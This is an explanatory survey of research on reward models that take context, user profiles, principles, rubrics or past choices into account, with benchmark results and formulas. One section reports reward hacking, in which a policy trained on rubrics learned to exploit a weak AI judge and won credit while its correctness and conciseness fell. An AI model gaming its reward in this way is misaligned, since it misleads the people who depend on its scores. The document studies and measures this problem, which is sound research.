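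The researchers started with about 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote two criteria and a response to suit each one, with instructions to avoid direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed". It then reviewed its own examples, with instructions to reject any that were doubtful, which left about 32,000 pairs. Finally, it wrote the scenarios and reviewed those too, which left 10,167 pairs for training and 1,000 for testing.

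### How models performed in 2024

Without context, every model scored between 49% and 52% on the RPR test pairs. The table shows pairwise accuracy with context. The profiles column uses the same test pairs, relabelled to fit five invented users. The system prompts column uses 918 pairs from Multifaceted Bench, another team's dataset.

| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Profiles | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
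| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 74.6% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% | 67.9% |
| Mistral RM, context-aware | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% | 78.7% |

Accuracy fell as the context became less specific, which fits the conjectured trade-off. A criterion states the deciding feature, a scenario only implies it, and a single profile has to cover every prompt. The evidence is rough because the profile labels came from a separate process that had its own errors.

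The last row shows a scalar reward model that Pitis and colleagues made by training Mistral RM on about 34,000 examples. About 60% came from RPR, and the rest were ordinary preference pairs with an uninformative context such as "Overall quality" or "N/A". This training did little harm to accuracy without context, which fell by at most 0.4 points on three general benchmarks. Training on the same data also raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter reward model on scenarios from 65.5% to 90.9%, well above the 70-billion-parameter Llama without such training.

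The scores of 98.5% and 96.2% come from test examples made the same way as the training examples. The rise from 67.9% to 78.7% on system prompts is better evidence of a general skill. Another version, trained on different data that included Multifaceted Bench's own training set, scored higher on system prompts (84.7%) but lower on RPR scenarios (86.1%), so each version did better than the other on the kind of context it had trained on.

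The models did worse with unusual contexts. Pitis and colleagues took pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous chatbots, and added a context that asked for bad examples and said poor responses should be rated higher. UltraRM still gave the higher score to the response people had preferred in 71.9% of pairs, compared with 77.1% without the added context. The context-aware model's rate fell from 77.2% to 51.8%. A complete reversal would have brought it to about 23%. Llama 3 Instruct (70B) came closer to a complete reversal, at 35.2%.

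Research on mathematical and other reasoning tasks suggests one reason why context has so little effect. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) altered the inputs of leading reward models and concluded that the scores depend more on whether a solution is internally coherent than on whether it answers the question. If the question only weakly affects the score, a sentence about the user may affect it even less.

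Identifying the context was also hard. When GPT-4 Turbo guessed a context for the original Chatbot Arena pairs from the prompt and the two responses, the context-aware model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 Turbo could also see which response the person had chosen. That figure overstates what a good context could achieve, because a context written with knowledge of the choice may just describe the winning response.

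### Scenarios and system prompts since 2024

Newer reward models still have difficulty matching a response to a situation. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 of them on 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles and then a prompt to suit each one, so each response is right for only one of the four prompts. When the task is to define armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

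The highest pairwise accuracy on RMGAP was 70.0%, from the scalar model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. No model picked the right response out of four more than 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If a model with 70% pairwise accuracy made its errors independently, it would rank the right response above all three alternatives only 34% of the time, so the errors seem to cluster on certain prompts. These scores are lower than those on RPR scenarios in 2024, but the tests differ too much to show a decline. The responses in RMGAP vary in style, such as formality and length, while those in RPR often differ in substance.

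Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice without changing its meaning. The Skywork model ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings in 58% of cases. A much larger generative model, Qwen3-235B, was almost exactly as accurate when it ranked all four responses at once, but it ranked them identically in only 16% of cases. The measure is strict, since swapping the two worst responses counts as a change. Even so, a generative model's rankings can depend heavily on how a user phrases a request.

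Most reward models receive the context, prompt and response as one continuous text. Kim, Kang and Kim (2026) argue in *SyRuP* that the system prompt then becomes just another part of the preceding text, and built a scorer that keeps it separate. They leave the underlying language model unchanged and add a small network on top. As the response grows, this network compares the user's request and the text so far with a stored representation of the system prompt, giving most weight to the parts that matter at that point. It then scores each candidate next token.

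To train the network, Kim and colleagues average the token scores over each response and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to about 65,000 preference pairs, in which the chosen response follows the system prompt better. During generation, they add the network's score to the language model's score for each likely token. They also add a term for how much the system prompt raised that token's score compared with a neutral prompt.

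With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the language model, the method raised the score on Multifaceted Bench from 3.25 to 3.95 on a five-point scale, while the strongest alternative reached 3.74. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 3.91 to 4.32. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and the benchmark belongs to the same family as the training data. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses obey explicit instructions, the method only matched the strongest alternatives. Because the method combines the learned score with the third term, these results do not show how much of the gain comes from keeping the system prompt separate.

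### Writing a profile from a user's choices

An operator can write one system prompt for all users, but few users will write an accurate description of their own preferences. A language model can write this description for them from choices they have already made.

Pitis and colleagues tested this with five invented users. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 20 profiles, and the researchers discarded four because its choices for those users changed too often when the two responses were swapped. From the rest they picked five that led to clearly different choices, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test pairs as each user would. The researchers then gave GPT-4 Turbo a few of one user's choices on other prompts and asked it to group them, draft a profile, criticise the draft and revise it. The context-aware reward model used the revised profile to predict the user's labels.

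| Choices used to write the profile | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| 2 | 63.7% |
| 8 | 69.6% |
| 32 | 76.2% |
| True profile supplied | 80.3% |

Using 32 choices gave about 85% of the improvement that the true profile gave, and Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 choices are enough to get most of it. The benefit varied widely between users. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4% for one user whose tastes ran against the model's defaults, but only from 53.0% to 60.5% for another, for whom even the true profile gave 67.2%.

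A language model may also summarise the wrong things. In *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a simple test in which half of the users want to talk about cats and half about dogs. An untrained model summarised one user as preferring short, factual information. The responses the user chose were short and factual, but that had nothing to do with why the user chose them.

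PLUS trains a summariser and a reward model together, alternating between them so that each adapts to the other. The summariser writes a summary of a user's history, and the reward model uses that summary to score two responses. The summariser's reward rises as the reward model's loss on the user's actual choice falls.

Nam and colleagues tried this on simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. A reward model given no information about the user was 58.1% accurate. Adding summaries from an untrained model raised accuracy only to 59.9%, and a larger reward model with summaries from GPT-4o reached 59.3%. With trained summaries, accuracy was 69.4%, about the same as when the input stated the user's true preference. Trained summaries also worked better than putting the user's raw history in the input. When the simulated users could value any combination of four qualities, PLUS reached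 62.1%, compared with 70.6% when the input stated the true preferences.

A practical advantage of a written profile is that the user it describes can read it. Nam and colleagues suggest showing users their summaries and letting them edit or remove details, which users could not do with a list of numbers.

### Model-written labels and real users

The main weakness of the RPR results is that almost all the data came from one model. GPT-4 Turbo supplied the responses, contexts, profiles and profile-based choices, and then inferred profiles from those choices. Agreement with its labels does not guarantee agreement with people. Pitis and colleagues checked 200 examples without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the criteria labels and 95% of the scenario labels. But they had designed the dataset, and they were judging what a stated context implied rather than reporting their own preferences.

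The examples are also easier than real requests. Pitis and colleagues chose clear cases to avoid invalid labels, and accepted that the context would make the right response rather obvious. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each response to satisfy one criterion, and the context points to that criterion. Real profiles contain many irrelevant facts, and real responses differ in several ways at once. RPR is also mostly in English, and its conversations are all a single exchange.

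Other ways of generating data allow shortcuts that RPR prevents. *PersonaFeedback* (2025), a human-annotated benchmark, also describes 10,000 synthetic pairs for training reward models. In each pair, GPT-4o-mini wrote the chosen response with access to a user's profile and the rejected one without it. Training on these pairs improved results on personalisation benchmarks. However, the personalised response is always the chosen one, so a reward model could learn to reward signs of personalisation whether or not they suit the user. This shortcut fails in RPR because the response chosen in one context is rejected in the other.

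The gains are smaller when the choices come from real people. PRISM is a dataset of conversations between chatbots and 1,500 participants from 75 countries. When Nam and colleagues trained PLUS on 1,000 of them, its accuracy on new conversations with the same people was 62.9%, compared with 59.8% for an ordinary reward model. The gain was about 3 points, compared with 11 for the simulated users who valued helpfulness or honesty. The PLUS reward model performed poorly on people who were not in the training data.

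*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested written profiles on users of PRISM and Chatbot Arena, most of whom had supplied only a handful of choices. A language model first guesses which response a user chose and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to wrong guesses and, from the rest, keeps the set that best predicts some of the user's other choices. The model then writes a profile from that set, and the method adds a few of the user's past choices as examples.

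| Input to a Llama 3.3 70B judge | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Written profile | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples of past choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Profile and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

The examples helped, but the profile did not. Accuracy was low partly because Ryan and colleagues kept only pairs on which five automated judges strongly disagreed. Profiles did raise the accuracy of a smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, from 53.7% to 57.4% on Chatbot Arena, but with only 89 test users the margin of error was about four points. Adding profiles to reward models already trained on data from the same sites changed accuracy by about one point in either direction, well within the margin of error.

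PRISM participants had also described in a sentence or two what they wanted from a chatbot, and these statements provided a direct check on the profiles. GPT-4o-mini judged that profiles from the 70-billion-parameter model strongly matched their own user's statement in 56.1% of cases, and a randomly chosen user's statement in 46% to 47%. Much of the profiles' content was therefore general enough to fit other users too.

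More data and better models may help. Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by about 0.8 points with each additional choice between 2 and 15 choices. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 judged responses more accurately when it first inferred a persona for the user.

In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) measured how much information is lost when a model turns a person's past ratings into a profile. They trained one model to predict ratings with no information about the person, and others to predict them from a profile or from past ratings. They measured the information in the profile and in the past ratings by how much each reduced the average prediction loss on new ratings. If the loss is 1.00 with no information, 0.90 with past ratings and 0.93 with a profile, the profile has preserved 70% of the usable information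 in the past ratings.

On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, profiles written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70%. The profiles usually predicted ratings better than demographic details did, except on the political survey, where party affiliation was highly informative. On two of the datasets, assigning each person to one of eight shared profiles worked about as well as writing individual ones. Results for chat preferences, the task closest to reward modelling, were too noisy for a firm conclusion because the dataset was small.

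## Judging by stated principles and rubrics

A reward model given a user profile must infer what the user would want from a particular answer. A developer can remove that step by stating the criteria, either as a principle, such as "Prefer plain language to technical terms", or as a rubric, a list of items to check one by one. In the RPR tests, every model judged more accurately from a stated criterion than from a scenario or a profile. But someone has to write the criteria, and the reward model has to apply them instead of its default preferences.

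### Ranking responses by a principle

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained an 8-billion-parameter generative reward model to follow whatever principle it is given. The model takes a principle, a prompt and several responses, writes out its reasoning, scores each response from 1 to 5 and ranks them from best to worst. It does this in one call, whereas comparing every pair among ten responses takes 45 calls.

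In one of their examples, the principle is gentle teasing and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. A playful answer that advises against theft scores 5, and a humorous refusal scores 4. A jokey answer that starts listing tools for the theft scores 2, and a sober refusal scores 1. The model's ranking is inconsistent with its scores, because it puts the sober refusal above the list of tools. A policy trained on these scores would get more reward for jokingly helping with the theft than for soberly refusing.

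To make the training data, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, and set 50 aside for testing. Language models answered prompts, instructed to follow one of the other 150 principles, and four leading models of the time scored and ranked the answers. An algorithm then looked for the longest ordering in which at least three of those four models supported the order of every pair. This produced about 4,000 ranked lists, which no human checked.

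The reward model was trained with GRPO, as the policy. For each list, the model generated 20 evaluations. Agreement with the judges' consensus made up 85% of each evaluation's reward, and correct format made up the other 15%. A mistake lowers the reward more when the true difference is large. For example, if three responses deserve scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the top two lowers the reward more than swapping the bottom two.

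RewardAnything's benchmark, RABench, uses the 50 unseen principles. Two people checked each ranked list, and the researchers kept the 1,002 lists that both accepted, equivalent to 31,806 preference pairs. RewardAnything's pairwise accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B (the model it started from) and 82.5% for the much more expensive GPT-4.1. The best scalar reward model reached 71.4%. Accuracy fell to 73.9% when RewardAnything had to answer without reasoning, and to 62.3% when the researchers replaced GRPO with plain imitation of the consensus answers.

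The same four models labelled the training data and the benchmark, so part of RewardAnything's 81.9% score comes from having learned how those models judge. GPT-4.1 was one of the four and may have had a similar advantage, although Gemini 2.5 Pro, another of them, scored only 72.8%. The human check is weaker evidence than it could have been, because people accepted or rejected an existing ranking instead of producing their own.

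### Vague and conflicting principles

Yu and colleagues also varied the wording of the principle, using the hard pairs from the RM-Bench benchmark, each of which sets a correct, concise response against an incorrect, detailed one. Accuracy was 82.5% when the principle was to consider only correctness, and 81.6% when it was to put correctness first and use length only to break ties. Accuracy was markedly lower when the principle was to give the two equal importance.

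The principle "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" did worse than the almost empty "Good responses are preferred". Yu and colleagues conclude that when a principle lists aims without ranking them, the model is left to resolve conflicts between them. A simpler explanation is that the principle included detail as an aim and the incorrect response was more detailed. The reward model may have followed the principle well, but the principle may not have expressed what its author wanted. Rules for resolving the conflict help in either case. When a single long principle included such rules, 2,000 prompts were enough to train Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests more gently while refusing slightly fewer safe ones.

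Yu and colleagues did not test how much rephrasing a principle changes the scores, or whether a malicious user could write a principle that manipulates the scores.

### Yes-or-no principles

Two judges using a five-point scale may score the same response differently, one giving it a 3 and the other a 4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback) by asking only whether one response satisfies one principle. They take the principles from comments that people wrote.

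The team at NVIDIA started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments on each response. A language model turned the comments into judgements such as "code readability: no" and quoted the passage that supported each one. The team discarded judgements of "partially", then kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had raised something very similar. This cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, and merging the annotators' duplicates left 33,000. These contain 1,414 distinct principles, and more than half are single words such as "clarity". Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the extracted judgement in 88.9% of cases.

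The reward model learns to answer yes or no, given a prompt, a response and a principle. Its reward is:

r = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, the reward is 2.2. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is 0 for any prompt, so the score has a fixed reference point that a Bradley-Terry score lacks.

Wang and colleagues built a scalar version, which computes this reward immediately, and a generative version, which generates reasoning first. They tested both on PrincipleBench, their own set of 487 response pairs with human labels for seven qualities, including accuracy, relevance and lack of repetition. All three annotators had to agree on each label, and exactly one response in each pair satisfies the principle. The table also shows results on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise the correct answers to difficult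 questions.

| Reward model | PrincipleBench | JudgeBench | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLBFF, scalar | 91.6% | 76.3% | under 0.1 seconds |
| RLBFF, generative | 83.8% | 81.4% | over 10 seconds |
| Bradley-Terry, no principle | 89.5% | 68.9% | under 0.1 seconds |
| RewardAnything | 73.5% | 62.6% | over 10 seconds |

PrincipleBench has the same weakness as Preference Bench. An ordinary reward model that isn't given the principle comes within about two points of the best result (third row), because the accurate, relevant or unrepetitive response is usually the better one anyway. Ordinary scalar models score only 63% to 71% on RABench, so it depends more on the principle.

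RewardAnything's low scores have two causes. Models given both responses at once must choose correctly in both orders, which is a stricter test than scoring each response separately. RewardAnything also favours whichever response comes first. On JudgeBench, it was right 77.1% of the time when the correct response came first and 65.1% when it came second. Wang and colleagues also corrected RewardAnything's overall RM-Bench score from 86.4% to 83.1%, because Yu and colleagues had averaged the results differently from the benchmark.

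The generative RLBFF model was worse than the scalar one at judging relevance, with 79.7% of its judgements correct against 94.9%. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code keep judging correctness even when the principle concerns something else. Someone also has to choose a suitable principle. For JudgeBench, the researchers matched the principle to each category of question, and when they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the scalar model's score fell from 76.3% to 70.9%.

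### Combining criteria into one reward

Most requests call for several criteria at once. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, combine them with a weighted average:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the criterion's weight. Suppose the warfarin question has a rubric with three criteria. Response A, the technical one, meets only the criterion about doses, and response B, the plain one, meets the other two.

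| Criterion | Met by | Weight for a doctor | Weight for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which doses to withhold | A | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Lists signs of bleeding | B | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Explains any medical terms | B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Reward for A** | | 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625 | 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15 |
| **Reward for B** | | 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375 | 1.7 / 2.0 = 0.85 |

The judge gives the same verdicts in both cases, but the new weights reverse the ranking. Response A wins whenever the weight on doses is greater than the other two combined.

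Gunjal and colleagues had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and label them as essential, important, optional or pitfalls to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They also tried giving a judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating out of ten. Policies trained on the single rating did better overall, but developers can no longer see or set how much each criterion counts. On 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, a policy trained this way scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% for one trained on ratings from a judge without a rubric. The score was only 32.0% when the models wrote the rubrics without seeing a reference answer. Using one generic rubric for all prompts also did poorly, because it missed what each prompt required.

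Weights do not fully control influence if the judge gives graded scores, such as the difference between ln P(yes) and ln P(no). *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain, Δ, as the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that do not. The criterion's real influence is its weight times its gain, w × Δ. Suppose the judge is less confident about doses, so that criterion has a gain of 4 while the other two have gains of 10. Under the doctor's weights, A gets 1.0 × 4 = 4 and B gets 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 6, so B wins even though the weights favour A.

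Fan and colleagues found that, on one dataset, giving every criterion the same gain reduced the share of response groups that a judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. This was partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. With plain yes-or-no verdicts, the judge ranked only 31.4% of groups correctly, since many responses were tied. Fan and colleagues got their best results by capping how far any one criterion can separate two responses.

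A weighted average also lets strengths make up for a dangerous fault. A response with a wrong dose could still score well by listing symptoms and explaining its terms. *V-Rubrics* (2026) prevents this with a veto, so one confirmed pitfall cancels all other credit. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks responses by hard rules and uses graded principles only to break ties. About 41% of pairs tied on the rules, and the principles favoured the better response in only 58% to 59% of those ties.

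### What a rubric leaves out

Listing what a good answer contains is easier than listing every way an answer can go wrong, so rubrics can miss some faults. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), several of whom had worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, studied the consequences in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, using a judge that agreed with a panel of three leading models on 92% of criteria. The panel then compared the trained model with the original. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not.

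Completeness rose by 1.07 on a seven-point scale, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things a response should contain and only 8.6% on errors and other things to avoid. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell slightly. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they have not yet tested whether more negative criteria would solve the problem.

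A weak judge adds errors of its own. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, the policy learned to exploit it. The whole panel rejected 39% of the policy's newly credited criteria early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, giving credit when a response met half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or mentioned the right topic without making the right claim.

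This weakens the earlier HealthBench result, because Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to reward the policies and to grade them. Their policies also improved on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge has little room for error, so using the same model for both roles probably doesn't explain all of the gains.

Judges can also misapply criteria that are clear and complete. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes verdicts on one criterion that shift depending on the other criteria in the same call. Mahmoud and colleagues checked all the criteria for a response in one call, so their verdicts may have this problem. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents evidence that a criterion's wording can help predict the verdict even without the response. One remedy is to fix the interpretation of each criterion before scoring and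 require the judge to cite evidence from the text. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), this made scores more stable when the researchers reworded or reordered the criteria.

### Rubrics for one user

A rubric can also be specific to one user. A separate planner model can predict the rubric, or the reward model can write it from the user's past choices, as in *P-GenRM* (Alibaba, ICLR 2026).

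P-GenRM receives the new request, the candidate responses and three of the user's earlier choices. It then writes an "evaluation chain", which contains a description of the user that is relevant to the request, a list of weighted criteria, and a score for each response. The criteria change with the subject. For one example user, values and openness together count for 10 points out of 100 when the request is for music recommendations, and 20 when the question is whether people are responsible for immoral acts.

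P-GenRM's training has three stages. The model first imitates successful evaluation chains written by OpenAI's o3. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it receives one point for scoring the user's chosen response higher and up to half a point for a chain that covers preferences the user has stated. P-GenRM has to infer those preferences, because only the judge that awards the half point is given them. The last stage adds harder response pairs. On Chatbot Arena users, the 8-billion-parameter version was 56.4% accurate before training, 66.8% after imitation and 72.7% after the last stage.

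More computation at test time improves the result further. P-GenRM can write several chains for the same user and average the scores. It can also use other people's preferences. The team sorted users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences and adjusted each group's centre to predict its members' choices. For each request, P-GenRM finds the most similar users in the nearest group, scores the responses as each of them would, and adds the average of those scores to the user's own score.

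| Chains for the user | Similar users | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The best earlier methods with a model of this size reached 69.8% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM, the latter with an ordinary reward model that had no information about the user. The best setting adds about three points to P-GenRM's basic accuracy. Similar users contribute less to this gain than one would expect from the design, because 32 chains for the user alone do almost as well, within the margin of error. They mainly save computation. Using sixteen similar users eliminates the gain, presumably because the additional ones have less in common with the user.

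P-GenRM depends on having a few past choices. Its accuracy on Chatbot Arena fell to 64.6% with two past choices instead of three, while a fourth brought no improvement. Evidence from other settings is thin. In a test using personal questions from another site, in three subject areas, reward models ranked six language models. P-GenRM's average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for the much larger Qwen3-235B. The gap of 0.019 is the smallest difference the measure can show with only six models to rank.

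Writing chains also takes time. On eight A100 processors, the Chatbot Arena test took 14 minutes with one chain per judgement and 23 minutes with the best setting. *P-GenRM* acknowledges that a model would be faster if it output a score directly.

### Scoring attributes against a target

A weighted average treats more of each quality as better, but a user may want a moderate amount. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe what a user wants as a target, with a value from 0 to 1 for each attribute. A language model scores the responses on one attribute at a time, with a definition and five similar examples, already scored, to guide it. A simple program then picks the response with the smallest distance from the target:

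distance = √Σ(s_k − t_k)²

Here s_k is the response's score on attribute k and t_k is the target. Suppose a user wants helpfulness of 1.0 and verbosity of 0.25. A response that scores 1.0 on both is at a distance of 0.75. A response that scores 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.25 on verbosity is at a distance of 0.25, so it ranks higher. A weighted average of the same scores would pick the more verbose response for any positive weights.

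Adams and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer2 responses, which people had rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the method found the response closest to the target in 68.4% of cases, compared with 57.2% when the same model was given the target in its prompt and chose directly. On a dataset of moral questions, the figures were 58.9% and 54.8%, not far above chance. Models that chose directly did especially badly when the target called for low values, because they tended to choose responses with high ones. Using a formula for the final choice reduced this bias.

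The test favours the method somewhat, since it defines the right response by the same distance formula the method uses. Its targets are also arbitrary combinations of values, and few real users want an answer low in correctness. P-GenRM's accuracy figures come from choices people actually made, so the two sets of results are not comparable.

P-GenRM can generate a new criterion for each request, while attribute scoring does not measure anything outside its fixed list, such as humour. Attribute scoring also weights every attribute in the target equally, and someone has to supply the target. It needs a separate prompt for each attribute, which makes it slower than the alternatives Adams and colleagues tested. But its scores do not depend on the user, so a developer can store them and reuse them for any of the 3,125 possible targets on HelpSteer2. P-GenRM has to generate a new chain for every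 user and request.

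## Inferring preferences from a user's past choices

P-GenRM and *SynthesizeMe!* turn a user's past choices into criteria or a profile before judging new responses. A simpler method puts those choices directly into the reward model's input, each as a prompt with two responses marked "chosen" and "rejected". The model then has to infer what the user wants from these examples as it judges new responses. Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in their input without any change to their parameters, an ability called in-context learning. Ryan and colleagues found that such examples made a large judge model more accurate, while a written profile did not.

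The labels carry little information. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) point out in *FSPO* that N choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Four choices can therefore distinguish at most 16, and fewer if those users agree on some of the pairs. The text around the labels is much longer, and a model can react to it without using the labels. To test whether a model has inferred a preference, researchers reverse the labels and leave the text unchanged. Two studies from 2026 did this and got very different results.

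### A probability with a limit on confidence

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, trained a reward model to use examples of this kind. They call the method Variational In-Context Reward Modeling, or ICRM. For each response, ICRM outputs two numbers: a utility u, which works like the usual score, and a confidence s. For responses A and B, it combines them like this:

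μ = σ(u(A) − u(B))

τ = softplus(s(A)) + softplus(s(B)) + 1, where softplus(x) = ln(1 + e^x)

Here μ is the Bradley-Terry probability that the user prefers A, and τ sets how precise that estimate is. They define a Beta distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters μτ and (1 − μ)τ. Its mean is μ, and it narrows as τ grows. If μ is 0.75, the standard deviation is 0.19 when τ is 4 and 0.07 when τ is 40.

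If the user chose A, the training loss is:

loss = −E[ln z] + λ(N) · KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

In the first term, z is a probability drawn from the model's Beta distribution, so the loss falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. The second term is a penalty that uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the distribution is from Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The penalty's weight, λ(N), is a constant λ divided by the number of examples in the input, N, so the penalty weakens as N grows.

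Without the penalty, the loss would keep falling as μ approached 1, as it does in Bradley-Terry training. With the penalty, Hong and colleagues proved that the loss for each pair has a single minimum. The proof rewrites the two terms as λ(N) times the divergence from another distribution, Beta(1 + 1/λ(N), 1), plus a constant. The loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs exactly that distribution:

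τ* = 2 + 1/λ(N)

μ* = (1 + 1/λ(N)) / (2 + 1/λ(N))

With a penalty weight of 1, the best probability is 2/3 and τ is 3, the standard Bayesian answer for an observer who starts with no opinion and sees one choice. This probability corresponds to a utility gap of 0.69. With λ = 0.1 and eight examples, the weight is 0.0125. The best probability rises to 81/82, or about 0.99, which corresponds to a utility gap of 4.4, and τ rises to 82, as if the observer had seen the same choice 80 times.

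The best τ depends only on the prior and the penalty weight. If users in identical situations chose A only 70% of the time, the same algebra would give a μ of about 0.70 but leave τ at 82. The best τ therefore reflects how many examples the model received, not how consistent or informative they were. The theorem covers only the probabilities that the reward model assigns to training pairs, not the behaviour of a policy, although Hong and colleagues describe it as a guarantee against overoptimisation.

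### What the examples change

Hong and colleagues trained ICRM on the base versions of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Each training pair came from Skywork's preference data and followed 1 to 16 examples from the same data. The researchers tested the Qwen version on the four subjects of RM-Bench, using examples from the same subject as each test pair.

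| Reward model | Chat | Safety | Code | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRM, 1 example | 48.2% | 85.6% | 50.2% | 58.0% | 60.5% |
| ICRM, 8 examples | 66.6% | 91.7% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 67.6% |
| ICRM, 64 examples | 70.1% | 95.4% | 55.4% | 62.1% | 70.8% |
| Fixed Bradley-Terry model, no examples | 69.3% | 96.0% | 53.2% | 62.1% | 70.2% |

Going from 1 to 64 examples raised ICRM's average accuracy on RM-Bench by about 10 points, and chat accounted for just over half of that gain. But a fixed reward model scored 70.2% with no examples, and the 0.6-point difference between the two models is smaller than the variation between ICRM's runs. RM-Bench mostly tests general quality, which a fixed model can learn in training. The results show that ICRM uses its examples, but they give little reason to prefer it to a fixed model when everyone shares the same standard.

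Fixed models did worse with the same examples added to their input. With 64 examples, the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.8%, and another fixed model's fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. Reward models therefore seem to need training on examples before they can benefit from them. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* reached a similar conclusion with synthetic data in which either response could be right, depending on the user. Off-the-shelf language models made poor use of past feedback, and fine-tuning was "almost necessary".

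Hong and colleagues then reversed the label of every example in two datasets about safety, helpfulness and honesty, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched the reversed label. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, to as high as 89%, even though the examples now favoured harmful or dishonest responses.

Hong and colleagues also tested ICRM on mixed preferences. They reversed from 0% to 100% of the labels in a set of safety examples, in steps of 10 points, and then tested the model on moral dilemmas from a different source. If 30% of the labels were reversed, the ideal model would follow the reversed preference on 30% of the dilemmas. ICRM's average distance from this ideal was 9.9 points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64. Qwen3-4B used as a generative judge was further from the ideal in every case. They chose their main version of ICRM partly because it did best on this test,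 but all four versions they compared beat the judge.

Whether a reward model should match the mixture depends on why the labels conflict. If the examples come from a population in which 30% of people hold the minority view, matching the proportions represents that population. But if one person made three mistakes in ten choices, the best prediction is always that person's majority preference. A model that predicted this perfectly would be 18 points from the ideal on this test, a much larger error than ICRM's. ICRM's low error therefore shows that its choices shift gradually with the mixture, not that it can infer one person's standard from noisy choices.

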